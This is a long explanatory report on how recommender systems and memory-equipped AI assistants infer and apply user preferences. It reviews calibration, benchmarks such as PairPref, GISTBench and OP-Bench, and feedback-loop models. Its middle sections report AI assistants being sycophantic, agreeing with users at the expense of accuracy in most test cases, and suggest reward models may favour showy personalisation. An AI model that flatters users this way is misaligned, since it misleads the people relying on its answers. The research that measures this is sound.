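Repeated choices are stronger evidence of a preference when the chosen item is scarce. Someone with no preference will always take five red discs from an all-red box, but will do so only about once in 32 tries from a large box that is half red, and about once in 5,300 from one that is 18% red. In one study, toddlers of 18 to 24 months watched an adult take five toys of a kind that made up either 18% or 82% of the box. The adult played happily with the toys in both cases, but the toddlers inferred a preference only when the toy was scarce, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*. Consistent choices, time spent with the toys and positive attention to them were not enough. Those cues are similar to the repeat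 views, watch time and likes that a platform records.

When the box held only red discs, children chose the red disc slightly more often than guessing would produce, although the difference was not statistically significant. Lucas and colleagues suggest that Squirrel could have taken nothing, so taking a disc was weak evidence of liking discs. When they added that option to their model, its predictions came closer to the children's answers. Similarly, a person using a phone can close the app, so watching cat videos in an all-cat feed is some evidence that they prefer cat videos to leaving, but no evidence of how they feel about dog videos.

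Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that adults did not follow the size principle consistently, though they followed it more often when the experiment made it explicit that the examples came from the category itself. A builder who checks inferred profiles by asking whether they look right relies on the same inconsistent intuition.

### When the list is narrower than the profile

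Even a correct profile can produce recommendations that reflect only one of a person's interests. Steck, a researcher at Netflix, illustrated this with a viewer who has played 70 romance films and 30 action films. Suppose a system has only those proportions to go on and must fill ten slots to predict the viewer's next films as accurately as possible. Romance is the most likely genre for every slot, so the viewer gets ten romances. Each guess at the genre is right 70% of the time. Drawing genres at random in the viewer's own proportions would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%).

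A recommender that takes popularity into account can still leave out a viewer's smaller interest. In MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, Steck found that a genre's top film is about 2.1 times as likely to attract a viewer as its tenth. But a viewer whose history is 70% romance and 30% action is 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action, so even the tenth romance ranks above the top action film, and a list of ten contains only romances. If the history were 65% romance, the ratio would be 1.86 and the list would include at least one action film. A small difference in the history can therefore remove an interest from the list. If two people share the account and only one of them watches the action films, that person gets no recommendations.

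The effect also appears in real data. Steck looked at the tenth of test users whose recommendations matched their histories worst. Documentaries made up about 3% of what these users had played and almost none of the 50 films the system recommended.

His remedy, calibration, leaves the profile alone and reorders the list. It chooses the films that give the highest value of

(1 − λ) × sum of predicted scores − λ × mismatch

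where the mismatch compares each genre's share of the history, p, with its share of the list, q:

mismatch = sum over genres of p × log(p/q)

The weight λ sets how much the mix matters. Because the logarithm is infinite when a genre is missing, Steck blends 1% of p into q. For the viewer in the example, a list of ten romances has a mismatch of 1.13. Replacing one romance with an action film brings most of the benefit, cutting the mismatch to 0.15. A second replacement cuts it to 0.03, and a third brings it to zero. The system builds the list one film at a time, adding whichever film improves the total most.

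Steck hid 1% of the plays in MovieLens and counted how many of them turned up in each user's top ten.

| λ | Hidden plays found in the top ten | Average mismatch in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.9% | 0.677 |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 0.274 |
| 0.8 | 17.0% | 0.128 |
| 0.99 | 9.0% | 0.054 |

Moderate calibration (λ = 0.5) removes more than half the mismatch and lowers accuracy by one percentage point. Near-perfect calibration reduces accuracy by more than half. This measure probably overstates the loss, because it counts a good suggestion as a miss if the viewer had never come across it.

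Later work suggests that the conflict lies partly in how accuracy is defined. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) starts from the fact that a person can watch only one film at a time. Suppose a viewer wants romance with probability 0.7 and action with probability 0.3, and watches the best film on the list in the genre they want. Films of the wrong genre are worth nothing, and the values of the others follow an exponential distribution, with many modest films and a few excellent ones. The k-th film of a genre then raises the expected value of the best one in proportion to 1/k. The seventh romance therefore adds 0.7/7 = 0.1, and the third action film adds 0.3/3 = 0.1. An eighth romance or a fourth action film would add less, so the best list of ten is seven romances and three action films.

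Steck's proportions thus follow from the list's purpose, without a separate rule about fairness to minor interests. But the exact split depends on the assumed distribution. If all suitable films were equally good, one from each genre would be enough.

### Which history to match

*Calibrated Recommendations: Survey and Future Directions* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) identified 53 papers on calibration. It points out that old preferences may no longer matter, and that calibrating to a history with only one theme can make the recommendations less varied. Steck addresses the second problem by mixing a small share of every genre into the target.

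The 70% in a viewer's history partly reflects what the service offered. If it offered mostly romance, matching the history reproduces that earlier selection along with the viewer's taste. Testing for this requires running the system through several rounds of recommendation and retraining. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) note in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* that most studies of such fixes do not do this.

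Spotify found that the historical average also fails to distinguish Monday morning from Saturday night. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company sets the mix of music and podcasts on its home page. A neural network uses the user's past listening, the time, the day and the device to estimate the chance that the user will play something under each of several possible mixes. The system takes the mix with the highest estimate as its target and reorders the page with Steck's formula. In 1.5% of cases it tries another mix, usually one close to the user's historical proportions, to learn how people respond.

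In a live test, the system raised the share of podcast suggestions that led to a stream by 36.6%, and total listening time by 1.28%, compared with calibration to the previous 90 days. Spotify has used it since March 2025. The large gain for podcasts suggests that the 90-day average was a poor guide to particular moments, even though it described the three months correctly. However, the network learns when people press play, and Feijer and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only short-term engagement, so the result does not show that users would endorse the new mix.

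### Profiles written by language models

When a profile stored as a vector overgeneralises, the person it describes cannot read it to find the mistake. Language models can write a profile in words, as Meta's CLEAR does, and a phrase such as "Italian cooking recipes" can at least be checked. But such a phrase can also sound convincing when there is very little evidence for it. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a person's history supports the interests that a model infers from it.

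The model receives the history as a numbered list, in batches of up to 100 events. Each entry contains a short description of an item and the person's action. The prompt instructs the model to describe specific interests in two to five words each and to cite the events behind each one. It also specifies how much evidence an interest needs, so inferring one from too little evidence violates an explicit rule.

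A second language model first discards any cited event unrelated to the claimed interest, and a program then counts the remaining events. To pass, an interest needs two deliberate positive actions (such as likes or shares), three passive ones (such as long watches), or one deliberate and two passive. It fails if the cited events include more than three skips or more than two dislikes.

In one worked example, a model infers that a user is interested in "NBA Basketball Highlights" from four videos. The user liked one, shared another and watched the other two for at least 90 seconds, so the inference passes. The model also infers an interest in "Italian Cooking Recipes" from four videos. The user watched one on carbonara for 45 seconds and one on ravioli for 30, and skipped one on knife skills and one on quick dinners. This inference fails because two passive signals are not enough without a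 deliberate one, such as a like or a share.

The researchers then sort the interests into 325 standard categories, so that five phrases about basketball count as one interest. The table gives the median results for six of the 11 models on the benchmark's main dataset of short-video histories. The second column gives the share of a model's claims that pass, calculated for each category and then averaged. The third compares the categories the model supported with all those that any tested model could support for that user.

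| Model | Claims with enough support | Supportable categories found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.1% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.6% | 38.4% |
| Claude 4.6 | 50.0% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 12.9% |

Fostiropoulos and colleagues conclude that the models' main problem is missing interests rather than inventing them, because every model has a higher figure in the second column than in the third. The second column should still concern a builder worried about overgeneralisation, since even the most careful model went beyond the evidence in nearly a fifth of its claims, and Claude 4.6 did so in half. Newer models may well do better. In the eight openly available models analysed for causes of failure, unsupported claims were almost always based on too few positive actions. Less often, the models overlooked signs of disinterest,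 with too many skips or dislikes playing a part in between 1% and 23% of failures.

The figures were worse for 593 real people who had also reported their interests in a survey. The share of claims supported by the history fell to 57.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and was 25% for Qwen3-VL-235B, another large model. Yet 57.1% of the interests that Qwen3-VL-235B predicted matched what people said about themselves, so many of its claims were apparently true even though the history didn't support them well enough. A model can do this by guessing common interests. Such guesses do well on average but fail for people with unusual interests.

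When the researchers gave GPT-OSS-120B 200 events at a time instead of 50, the supported share of its claims rose from 74.4% to 88.9%, and the number of interests it listed for a user fell from 109 to 49. They interpreted this as greater selectivity. Part of the change may come from the batch size itself, since larger batches produce fewer separate lists to merge, and three supporting events are easier to find among 200 than among 50.

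The main dataset also makes the task easier than it is in real life. To protect privacy, the researchers built each artificial user by pooling the histories of at least ten real people with the same ten interests, and they left out people with little activity. These artificial users therefore have plenty of evidence for every interest, whereas the temptation to overgeneralise is greatest with new users, who have little history. The pooling also shuffled the order of events, so nobody can tell whether three views were spread over three weeks or happened in one evening.

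People don't always agree on whether an item supports a phrase. Four people independently judged whether 1,000 cited items were relevant to the claimed interest, and they all agreed on 77%. They were divided on cases like whether a video about self-driving cars is evidence of an interest in electric vehicles. The rule also has a gap, because it limits the number of skips but doesn't account for what else was in the feed. Three long watches of cat videos pass the test whether cats were a tenth of the animal videos in the feed or all of them.

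## Deciding when a remembered preference applies

A well-supported profile can still lead to a bad answer. Suppose an assistant has correctly noted that a user loves very spicy food. When the user orders a dish to share, the assistant has to judge whether that preference applies. In 2026 several research groups built tests of this judgement, and most assistants did poorly on them.

### From a conversation to an answer

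An assistant with memory writes short notes about its user, stores them, retrieves some or all of them for a later request, and uses them in its answer. According to Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, ChatGPT may write notes after each exchange and Claude at the end of a session. In the simplest design, which many products follow, the software retrieves everything, so the model's input is:

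input = every stored memory + the new request

Nothing in this input marks which memories bear on the request, so the model has to work that out as it writes.

A false memory usually arises when the assistant records it. Suppose a user asks for a vegetarian recipe because a friend is visiting, and the assistant notes that the user is vegetarian. Every later use of that note is a mistake, and deleting it solves the problem. A true memory can still cause errors when the model applies it to the wrong situation. For example, a user checking their profile would approve an accurate note that they love very spicy food, and deleting it would make later dinner suggestions worse. Misuse of the note appears only in the answers, so inspecting the profile cannot reveal it.

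### The same preference in two situations

Lu and colleagues designed PairPref to isolate that last step. It contains 1,227 pairs, each made up of one preference, one request and two situations. In one pair, the user likes food to be mouth-numbingly hot and asks, "What should I order?" In the first situation, the user is choosing their own dinner at a noodle place and isn't sharing the bowl. In the second, they are sharing it with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The user has the same preference in both situations, but it should guide the answer only in the first. The model has to infer this from the hiccups, because it is never told outright whether to follow the preference.

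The pairs cover 45 preferences about things like food, films and daily routines. The two situations in a pair most often differ in whom the recommendation is for, but they can also differ in who the user is with or in the user's time, money, health or mood. The model always receives the preference in a list with 15 other memories, so its errors cannot be due to failed retrieval. The standard instructions are to use memories when relevant and not to force them in.

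Each model was tested in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, it chose from the same four replies in both situations. One reply followed the preference fully (hot pot with extra chillies), two set it aside, with or without acknowledging it, and one answered a different question. In the free-response format, the model wrote its own answer, and a second language model judged whether that answer relied on the preference and whether it suited the situation.

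The main measure for choosing is selectivity:

selectivity = use of the preference where it fits − use where it does not

Claude Opus 5 chose the preference-following reply in 76.4% of the situations that called for it and 11.5% of those that did not. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 64.9 points. A model that always or never followed the preference would score zero. The other measures count a pair of situations as correct only if the model handles both properly.

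| Model | Selectivity when choosing | Pairs right when choosing | Pairs right when writing | Preference used in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.6 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.6 | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.6 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.0 | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.5 | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
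| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.3 | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 17.7 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Seven of the eight models separated the situations reasonably well when choosing. When writing, none got more than 18.3% of pairs right, and they usually used the preference in both situations. Even for pairs where a model had chosen correctly in both situations, its written answers used the preference both times in 72% to 92% of cases.

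The coffee drinker at the market counter, whom Claude Opus 5 told to skip the self-serve urn, is one of these cases. The model correctly chose the reply recommending a hand-poured coffee when the user had plenty of credit, and the one recommending house drip coffee when the credit covered only the urn. But when it wrote its own reply to the second situation, it suggested spending the credit on a pastry and walking 35 to 40 minutes to a shop that pours to order. The judge failed this reply because it did not work within the user's credit, though some people who drink only hand-poured coffee might think it good advice.

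### How far to trust the figures

The language model GPT-5.5 wrote the pairs in PairPref, and another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, checked them and later judged the written answers. Two people independently reviewed 200 pairs, after the researchers had revised the situations in 107 of them. Both reviewers agreed with the intended labels in 90% of these pairs, and in another 8% both thought the preference belonged in the opposite situation. So the pairs are mostly sound, but the most striking results depend on DeepSeek's judgements of the written answers, which nobody compared with human judgements.

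The test may also treat compromises differently depending on whether a model chooses an answer or writes one. When it chooses, a milder hot pot with the chilli oil kept separate counts as setting the preference aside. When it writes, even implicit reliance on the preference counts as using it, so the same suggestion might count as a failure. Lu and colleagues also excluded pairs in which a written answer offered both options without committing to either, although some users would be happy with such an answer. They warn against directly comparing the success rates for choosing and writing.

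The high scores for choosing a reply are only partly evidence that a model can judge when a memory applies. When five models took that version without the memory list, their selectivity was still between 28 and 37 points, more than half of what they scored with it. They could often tell from the situation alone which reply was suitable.

Even so, the memory text clearly affects what models write. Lu and colleagues scored each written answer from 0 to 100 for its use of the preference. When the preference did not fit the situation, six models averaged between 65 and 84 with the memory list and between 8 and 16 without it.

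### Unrelated questions, formal letters and agreement

In PairPref, the preference at least concerns the subject of the request. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) put 1,700 questions to six models in *OP-Bench* and found that assistants also bring in memories unrelated to the request. In one example, a user who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, two web protocols. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for keeping personal details out of such answers, since it had none to include. With simple retrieval of past conversations it scored 78, and with three more elaborate memory systems it scored between 38 and 48.

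MEMOS, one of the elaborate systems, was also the best at recall. It answered 78% of questions about past conversations correctly, compared with 49% for simple retrieval. A developer who tested only recall would therefore choose MEMOS and get an assistant that brings up irrelevant personal details, such as the user's cooking in an explanation of web protocols, far more often than simple retrieval would.

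OP-Bench also tests for repetition, where a model gives nearly identical answers to different questions, and sycophancy, where it agrees with the user even when that makes its answer less accurate. Across all three problems, adding memory lowered the models' scores by 26% to 61%.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models for sycophancy and for leakage, in which a memory from one area of life distorts an answer about another. The median failure rates were 97% for sycophancy and 53% for leakage. The researchers searched for cases that cause these failures, so the rates don't show how often users meet them. They generated combinations of memories and questions, repeatedly varied the ones that made three models fail most clearly, and checked the results on three others.

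Formal letters are a simpler test, because their conventions are widely known. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the profiles of ten users. Each profile contained about 150 facts and five style preferences, such as a humorous tone or a nickname. The models then wrote to tax officials, companies that screen tenants for landlords, and other such recipients. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!"

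The models applied unsuitable preferences in 38% to 86% of cases, although all ten could recall every preference when asked. Yoon and colleagues conclude that models differ in how much they use preferences overall, not in how well they distinguish good uses from bad. Mistral 7B, a small model, fits this conclusion because it had the lowest rate of misapplication but also missed half of the suitable preferences. The four largest models fit it less well. They all applied between 87% and 89% of the suitable preferences, but their rates of misapplication ranged from 41% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Gemini 3 Pro. Evidently, a model can become better at leaving out unsuitable preferences without applying fewer suitable ones.

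A preference can also apply to different degrees. The RPEval test, from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, measures whether a model can tell when to ignore a preference, let it support the answer, or let it dominate. If a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to, the model should ignore the preference. People recognised such cases 86% of the time, and four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time. GPT-5 scored 12% and the older GPT-4.1 scored 28%, which the paper takes as evidence that more capable models do worse. Four models are too few to establish that trend, and the smallest model had the lowest score of all.

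### Assistants that ignore what they know

Failing to apply a remembered detail can be more dangerous than applying it too broadly. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) give the example of a user who mentions a peanut allergy in an email they ask the assistant to polish. The assistant stores the allergy correctly, but in a later conversation it recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts on top.

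The researchers tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences. For each preference, they asked one question about it directly, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and made one request where it ought to matter, such as planning a spring picnic. Even the best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16% when it had the full conversation history to read. Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations, raised this to 55%. Of the preferences they could recall, the systems were on average least likely to act on those about health.

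To find out why, Feng and colleagues took 722 cases in which the Mem0 system had recalled a preference but not acted on it.

- They gave the model the original conversation, which corrected 31% of the failures. In these cases the software had not retrieved the right material.
- If that did not help, they gave it a sentence stating the preference, which corrected another 53%. Here the model had failed to pick the preference out of the conversation.
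- The remaining 16% failed even with the preference stated outright.

These results seem to contradict PairPref, where models used preferences too much. But PairPref's preferences are plain sentences, usually on the same subject as the request. In the picnic case, the allergy may be buried in a long conversation, and the model has to connect pollen with picnics. Models may tend to use a memory when its wording obviously matches the request and miss it otherwise, whether or not the memory matters to the request.

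A developer who tells an assistant to use its memories less could therefore stop it from applying some irrelevant ones but also make it overlook more relevant ones. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Forgetting an allergy can put someone in hospital, while a bad coffee recommendation wastes an afternoon at most. It would make sense to require the assistant to check every stored allergy whenever food comes up, and to let it judge when tastes are relevant.

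### Possible causes

Lu and colleagues suggest that models use a preference simply because it concerns the same subject as the request. They gave a language model the preference, the request and the situation, and asked it to judge separately whether the preference was relevant and whether it should be applied. The model rated the preference relevant to both situations in 98.6% of pairs, but recommended applying it in 88% of the situations where it fitted and 25% of those where it did not. A model can therefore make the distinction fairly well when explicitly asked to. These results are consistent with the suggestion, but they don't show that models rely on relevance when they write.

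Another explanation is attention, the process by which a language model weights the parts of its input as it produces each word. In OP-Bench, memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjustment for length. The RPEval study found a similar effect in the example of the gift for a cat, where the remembered taste for lively reunions made words such as "lively" more probable in the answer. Lu and colleagues point out that attention weights alone do not establish a cause. Their results also count against the simplest version of this explanation, because neither cutting the list from 16 memories to five nor moving it elsewhere in the input consistently reduced misuse.

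Some products misapply remembered preferences partly because they retrieve irrelevant memories. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems returned entries even for questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed. But better retrieval would not have helped the coffee drinker, because their preference was closely related to the request.

Training may also reward visible personalisation. Yoon and colleagues suggest that developers train models to follow preferences without teaching them when not to. The best evidence for this is indirect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared answers to requests from their own ChatGPT histories. For each request, the same model wrote one answer with memories about the person and one without. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memories 39% of the time and the one without 42%, and otherwise rated them about the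 same. When the instructions pushed the model to personalise as much as possible, the figures were 35% and 49%.

Automatic judges chose personalised answers much more often than people did. Among the pairs where people had a strong preference, people chose the answer with memories 45% of the time. A language model acting as judge chose it 67% of the time, and a reward model, which scores answers during training, chose it 81% of the time. An assistant trained on such scores might learn to mention what it remembers whether or not users want it to. The study did not train an assistant this way, so this effect is a guess.

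### Stricter instructions

The cheapest remedy is to tell the model to be selective. Yoon and colleagues did this for formal letters, with large effects:

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied, before | After | Suitable preferences applied, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
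| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

In PairPref, a prompt that distinguished a true preference from an applicable one improved written answers much less. GPT-6 Astra improved most, from 17.9% of pairs right to 26.8%. Of the other four models tested, two improved slightly and two got slightly worse. The difference is probably because an instruction can easily prompt a model to apply a general rule, such as not joking with a loan officer, but there is no general rule for how hiccups should affect a dinner order.

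Reminding a model to judge whether each memory applies can even make it perform worse. The RPEval researchers collected failures from a commercial assistant and measured how often a model handled every preference in a case correctly. Such a reminder lowered this rate from 48% to 13%, while their method, RP-Reasoner, raised it to 73%. RP-Reasoner lists several things the user might mean, generates how the user would have phrased each one, and compares these phrasings with the actual request. For example, someone who wanted a party-themed present for their cat would probably have mentioned the party. The method then combines this comparison with an estimate of how plausible each meaning is for this user.

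A simpler design would make one decision about whether the preference applies and withhold it from the writing model if it does not. Lu and colleagues propose testing a step of this kind but have not reported results. Their figures allow a rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra, whose written answers averaged 78 for use of the preference where it fitted and 67 where it did not. Without memories, both averages were about 11. Suppose the system withheld the preference whenever the separate judgement of applicability was negative, and that its mistakes were unrelated to the writing model's. Then:

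use where it fits = 0.88 × 78 + 0.12 × 11 ≈ 70

use where it does not = 0.25 × 67 + 0.75 × 11 ≈ 25

The gap would grow from 11 points to about 45. The real gain might be smaller, since a situation that is hard to judge is probably also hard to write for.

### Grouping memories by area of life

Another remedy is to reorganise the memory list without changing the memories themselves. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort memories under headings such as "Health" and "Schedule", and let it add headings where the standard ones did not fit. Across seven models on PersistBench, this cut average leakage by 8.8 percentage points, from 56.2%. The models also failed to use helpful memories in 20.7% of cases, down from 23.3%.

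Filtering out memories that were not similar enough to the request cut leakage much further, to 24.4%. But the filter also removed helpful memories, so the models failed to use them in 71.3% of cases. Grouping barely changed sycophancy, which stayed at about 95%. It would probably do little for the noodle order either, since the preference for spicy food and the request for dinner belong under the same heading.

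### Learning from users' judgements

Developers could also train assistants on what users think of personalised answers. As a step towards this, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used the 291 comparisons in which people had a strong preference to build a model that predicts their choices. A language model proposed features that might explain those choices, such as whether the memories were relevant and whether the answer assumed too much about the user. The researchers then fitted a weight to each feature:

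log odds of preferring the answer with memories = constant + sum of weight × feature

This was 72.8% accurate at predicting the choices of people it had not seen. Always picking the answer without memories would have been right 55.0% of the time, and a language model acting as judge was right 58.1% of the time. There may be little room for improvement, because when people repeated their strong judgements three days later, they favoured the same answer only 73.9% of the time.

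The weights also suggest that an assistant trained to score well on this model might learn to write longer answers with more headings before it learned when to leave a memory out. An increase of one standard deviation in the relevance of the memories multiplied the odds by about 1.5. The same increase in how many more headings the answer with memories had than the other answer multiplied them by about 1.9, and greater relative length also had a larger effect than relevance. The researchers have not yet used the model for training.

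## Predicting whether a wrong inference will last, grow or fade

After a system draws a wrong inference, it keeps updating its estimate as the person responds, and the error may last, grow or fade. Much depends on whether the system still collects evidence that could contradict the inference, and a model small enough to work out by hand shows how.

### One topic in a feed

Suppose a system has to decide whether to keep showing someone videos on one topic. After each showing, it estimates the chance that the person will watch the next one:

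estimate = (1 + watches) / (2 + showings)

The estimate starts from a Beta(1,1) prior, which treats every chance of watching between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This prior counts as one imaginary watch and one imaginary skip, so the estimate begins at 0.5. The system shows the topic while the estimate is above 0.3. The person's true chance of watching is 0.5.

One such person in four will skip the first two videos. The estimate then drops to 0.25 and the system never shows the topic again, so no later response can correct the error. Another one in four will watch the first two videos, which raises the estimate to 0.75. This is just as wrong, but the system keeps showing the topic and the person keeps watching only half of the videos, so the estimate falls to about 0.57 after ten more showings and 0.52 after fifty.

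In this model, a false dislike (an estimate below the true chance) lasts, while a false like (an estimate above it) fades. Bad luck can also come a little later, for instance with four skips in the first five showings. About 36% of people lose the topic for good, although all of them would have watched half of the videos. Among those who began with two watches, fewer than 4% lose it.

How many people lose the topic depends heavily on the threshold. If the system required an estimate above 0.4, a single skip at the start would end the topic, and half of these people would lose it immediately. With a threshold of 0.2, it would take three skips in a row, which happens to one in eight. But a lower threshold also means showing more videos to people who don't want them.

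### The hot stove effect

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) described this asymmetry as a general feature of learning from experience. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. Learners who repeat what has gone well stop gathering evidence about what went badly. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) gives the example of people returning to restaurants they liked, where they find out whether the first good meal was a fluke. They rarely find out that a bad meal was a fluke, because they tend not to go back.

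Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias. It also makes the learner persist longer with options that are truly poor, the same trade-off as lowering the threshold.

A real recommender may show a topic less often rather than drop it altogether. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias remains even then. In its example, each learner takes two samples of something with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Learners whose first two samples average above zero take ten more, and the rest take only one more. Each learner then averages all their samples. The mean of these averages is −0.141, and 58.7% of them are below zero.

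The feed behaves in the same way. Suppose the system shows the topic one more time after two skips, but ten more times after two watches. Both estimates start with an error of 0.25. On average, the estimate after two skips rises from 0.25 to 0.30, which leaves an error of 0.20, while the estimate after two watches falls from 0.75 to 0.57, which leaves an error of 0.07.

Denrell found that the problem persists even for ideal Bayesian learners, who give less weight to small samples. Their beliefs are correct on average, but with normally distributed data more than half of the learners end up underestimating the true average. An audit that compared a platform's average prediction with its users' average behaviour would not reveal this.

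The model sometimes overstates how long false dislikes last because it treats each topic separately. In a recommender that places users and items on a shared map, watching study tips can also raise the score of an ADHD explainer that the person once skipped. However, the skip also lowered the scores of similar videos, so the system may no longer show the ones that would correct the error.

### When a false like does not fade

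If someone's true chance of watching a video on a topic is only 0.1, but their flatmate watched two on their account, the estimate starts at 0.75. It takes nine more showings on average to bring it down to 0.3, and each further misleading watch adds 3.5 showings. If the flatmate had watched 30 videos, it would take about 107 showings. The estimate would also be slow to fall for someone who has just finished choosing a wedding venue, unless the system gives less weight to old responses.

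So even an error that fades can be a nuisance for a long time. It may also never fade, for any of three reasons.

The signal may measure engagement when the builder cares about endorsement. Suppose a person watches half of the videos but is glad of only one in ten. The estimate settles at 0.5, which correctly predicts how often the person watches but is a poor guide to what they want. After 1,000 showings, the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.016, so there is almost no uncertainty left in it. The smart pantry had this problem with the Doritos.

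A skip may also count for less than a watch. There are good reasons for this, since people skip videos they would have liked on another day. But if a skip has weight w and the true chance is p, the estimate settles at

p / (p + w(1 − p))

For the person with a true chance of 0.1, this gives:

| Weight of a skip (a watch counts as 1) | Where the estimate settles | Does the system keep showing the topic? |
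|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | No |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | Yes |

If a recommender counts a skip as a quarter of a watch or less, it will keep showing someone a topic even when they skip nine out of ten videos on it. Hu, Koren and Volinsky weighted watched programmes 41 to 1 over unwatched ones, which made sense because viewers may never have noticed the unwatched ones. A recommender that applied the same ratio to videos the person saw and skipped would keep showing a topic they watch only twice in a hundred showings.

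Finally, exposure may change the person. Suppose the true chance starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.02 with each showing, up to a limit of 0.5. The table compares the average estimate for this person with the average estimate for someone who does not change.

| Showings after the two misleading watches | Person does not change | Person comes to like the topic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
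| 9 | 0.30 (topic ends) | 0.36 |
| 13 | – | 0.34 |
| 50 | – | 0.44 |
| 100 | – | 0.47 |

The changing person's estimate nearly reaches the threshold, then climbs towards 0.5. Some people would skip often enough early on to end the topic anyway. For the rest, an inference that was false when the system made it has become true, and later data cannot show that it was once wrong.

### Loops that grow

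In the last table, the person's interest stops rising at 0.5, whereas in theories of growing loops each response leads to a stronger one. Stoecker and colleagues distinguish loops in which a system retrains on the results of its own recommendations from loops in which people change their preferences in response to the recommendations. Either kind can grow without the other.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied how a user's interests change. In their simulation, the user's interest in each item is a number that sets the chance of a click. An interest of 0 means a 50% chance, and an interest of 5 means 99%. After a click, the interest changes by a small amount, and after a skip it changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. They call a loop degenerate if interest moves without limit away from where it began. They proved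 that this happens if the system shows an item endlessly, under the mild condition that high interest always has some chance of rising further and low interest some chance of falling further.

The recommender then affects only how fast interests move. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who received five items at a time from a pool of 100, and found that better predictions made the problem worse. Interests moved fastest when the system was given the ones that would grow most quickly, and next fastest when it was given the user's exact current interests. They moved more slowly when the system had to learn from clicks, and slowest when it chose items at random, though even random selection was degenerate in the end.

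These predictions depend on what happens to strong interests. In the simplest version of the theory, each showing multiplies the interest by 1 + k. If k is 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 6.7 after 20 showings. If k is −0.1, as it might be for someone who gets bored, it shrinks to 0.12. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that we typically don't know which rule real people follow. They also treat items as independent, so in their model a click on one cat video doesn't affect interest in another.

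In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) studied a recommendation system's training data by simulating 100 users with fixed preferences. Each user chose one new item per round. Users knew fairly accurately how much they would like each item, but they also favoured items near the top of the list. They would choose the tenth item over the first only if it seemed more than six times as good. The system then treated these choices as evidence of taste, without correcting for the effect of its own rankings.

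When the researchers trained the system only once, users' choices became slightly more similar to those of their most similar user than they would have been under ideal recommendations, but this excess similarity then faded. When they retrained the system after every round, the excess kept growing, and users did not like their choices correspondingly more. The users who got the least value from the system tended to be those whose choices became most similar to someone else's.

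The feed model shows how a position effect can make a wrongly inferred like persist. Suppose the person watches 10% of videos on a topic but 35% of those at the top of the feed, just because they come first. Once two stray watches have put the topic at the top, the estimate settles near 0.35 and the system keeps the topic there. The ranking now produces the evidence that supports it, even though the person's taste has not changed.

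### Preference amplification

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) modelled both a person who changes and a system that learns. They objected that Jiang and colleagues had ignored how recommenders choose items and how a reaction to one item informs predictions about others. Kalimeris and colleagues' system scores an item by taking the dot product of its vector and the user's, then converts this score into a predicted chance of a like.

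Their main assumption is that people react a little more strongly than the system predicts. They like items with positive scores slightly more often than predicted, and items with negative scores slightly less often. The gap is largest for moderate scores and fades for extreme ones, where opinions are already firm. For a fairly sensitive user and a score of 0.7, the system predicts a 67% chance of a like, but the true chance is 83%. For a score of −0.7, the predicted chance is 33% and the true chance is 17%.

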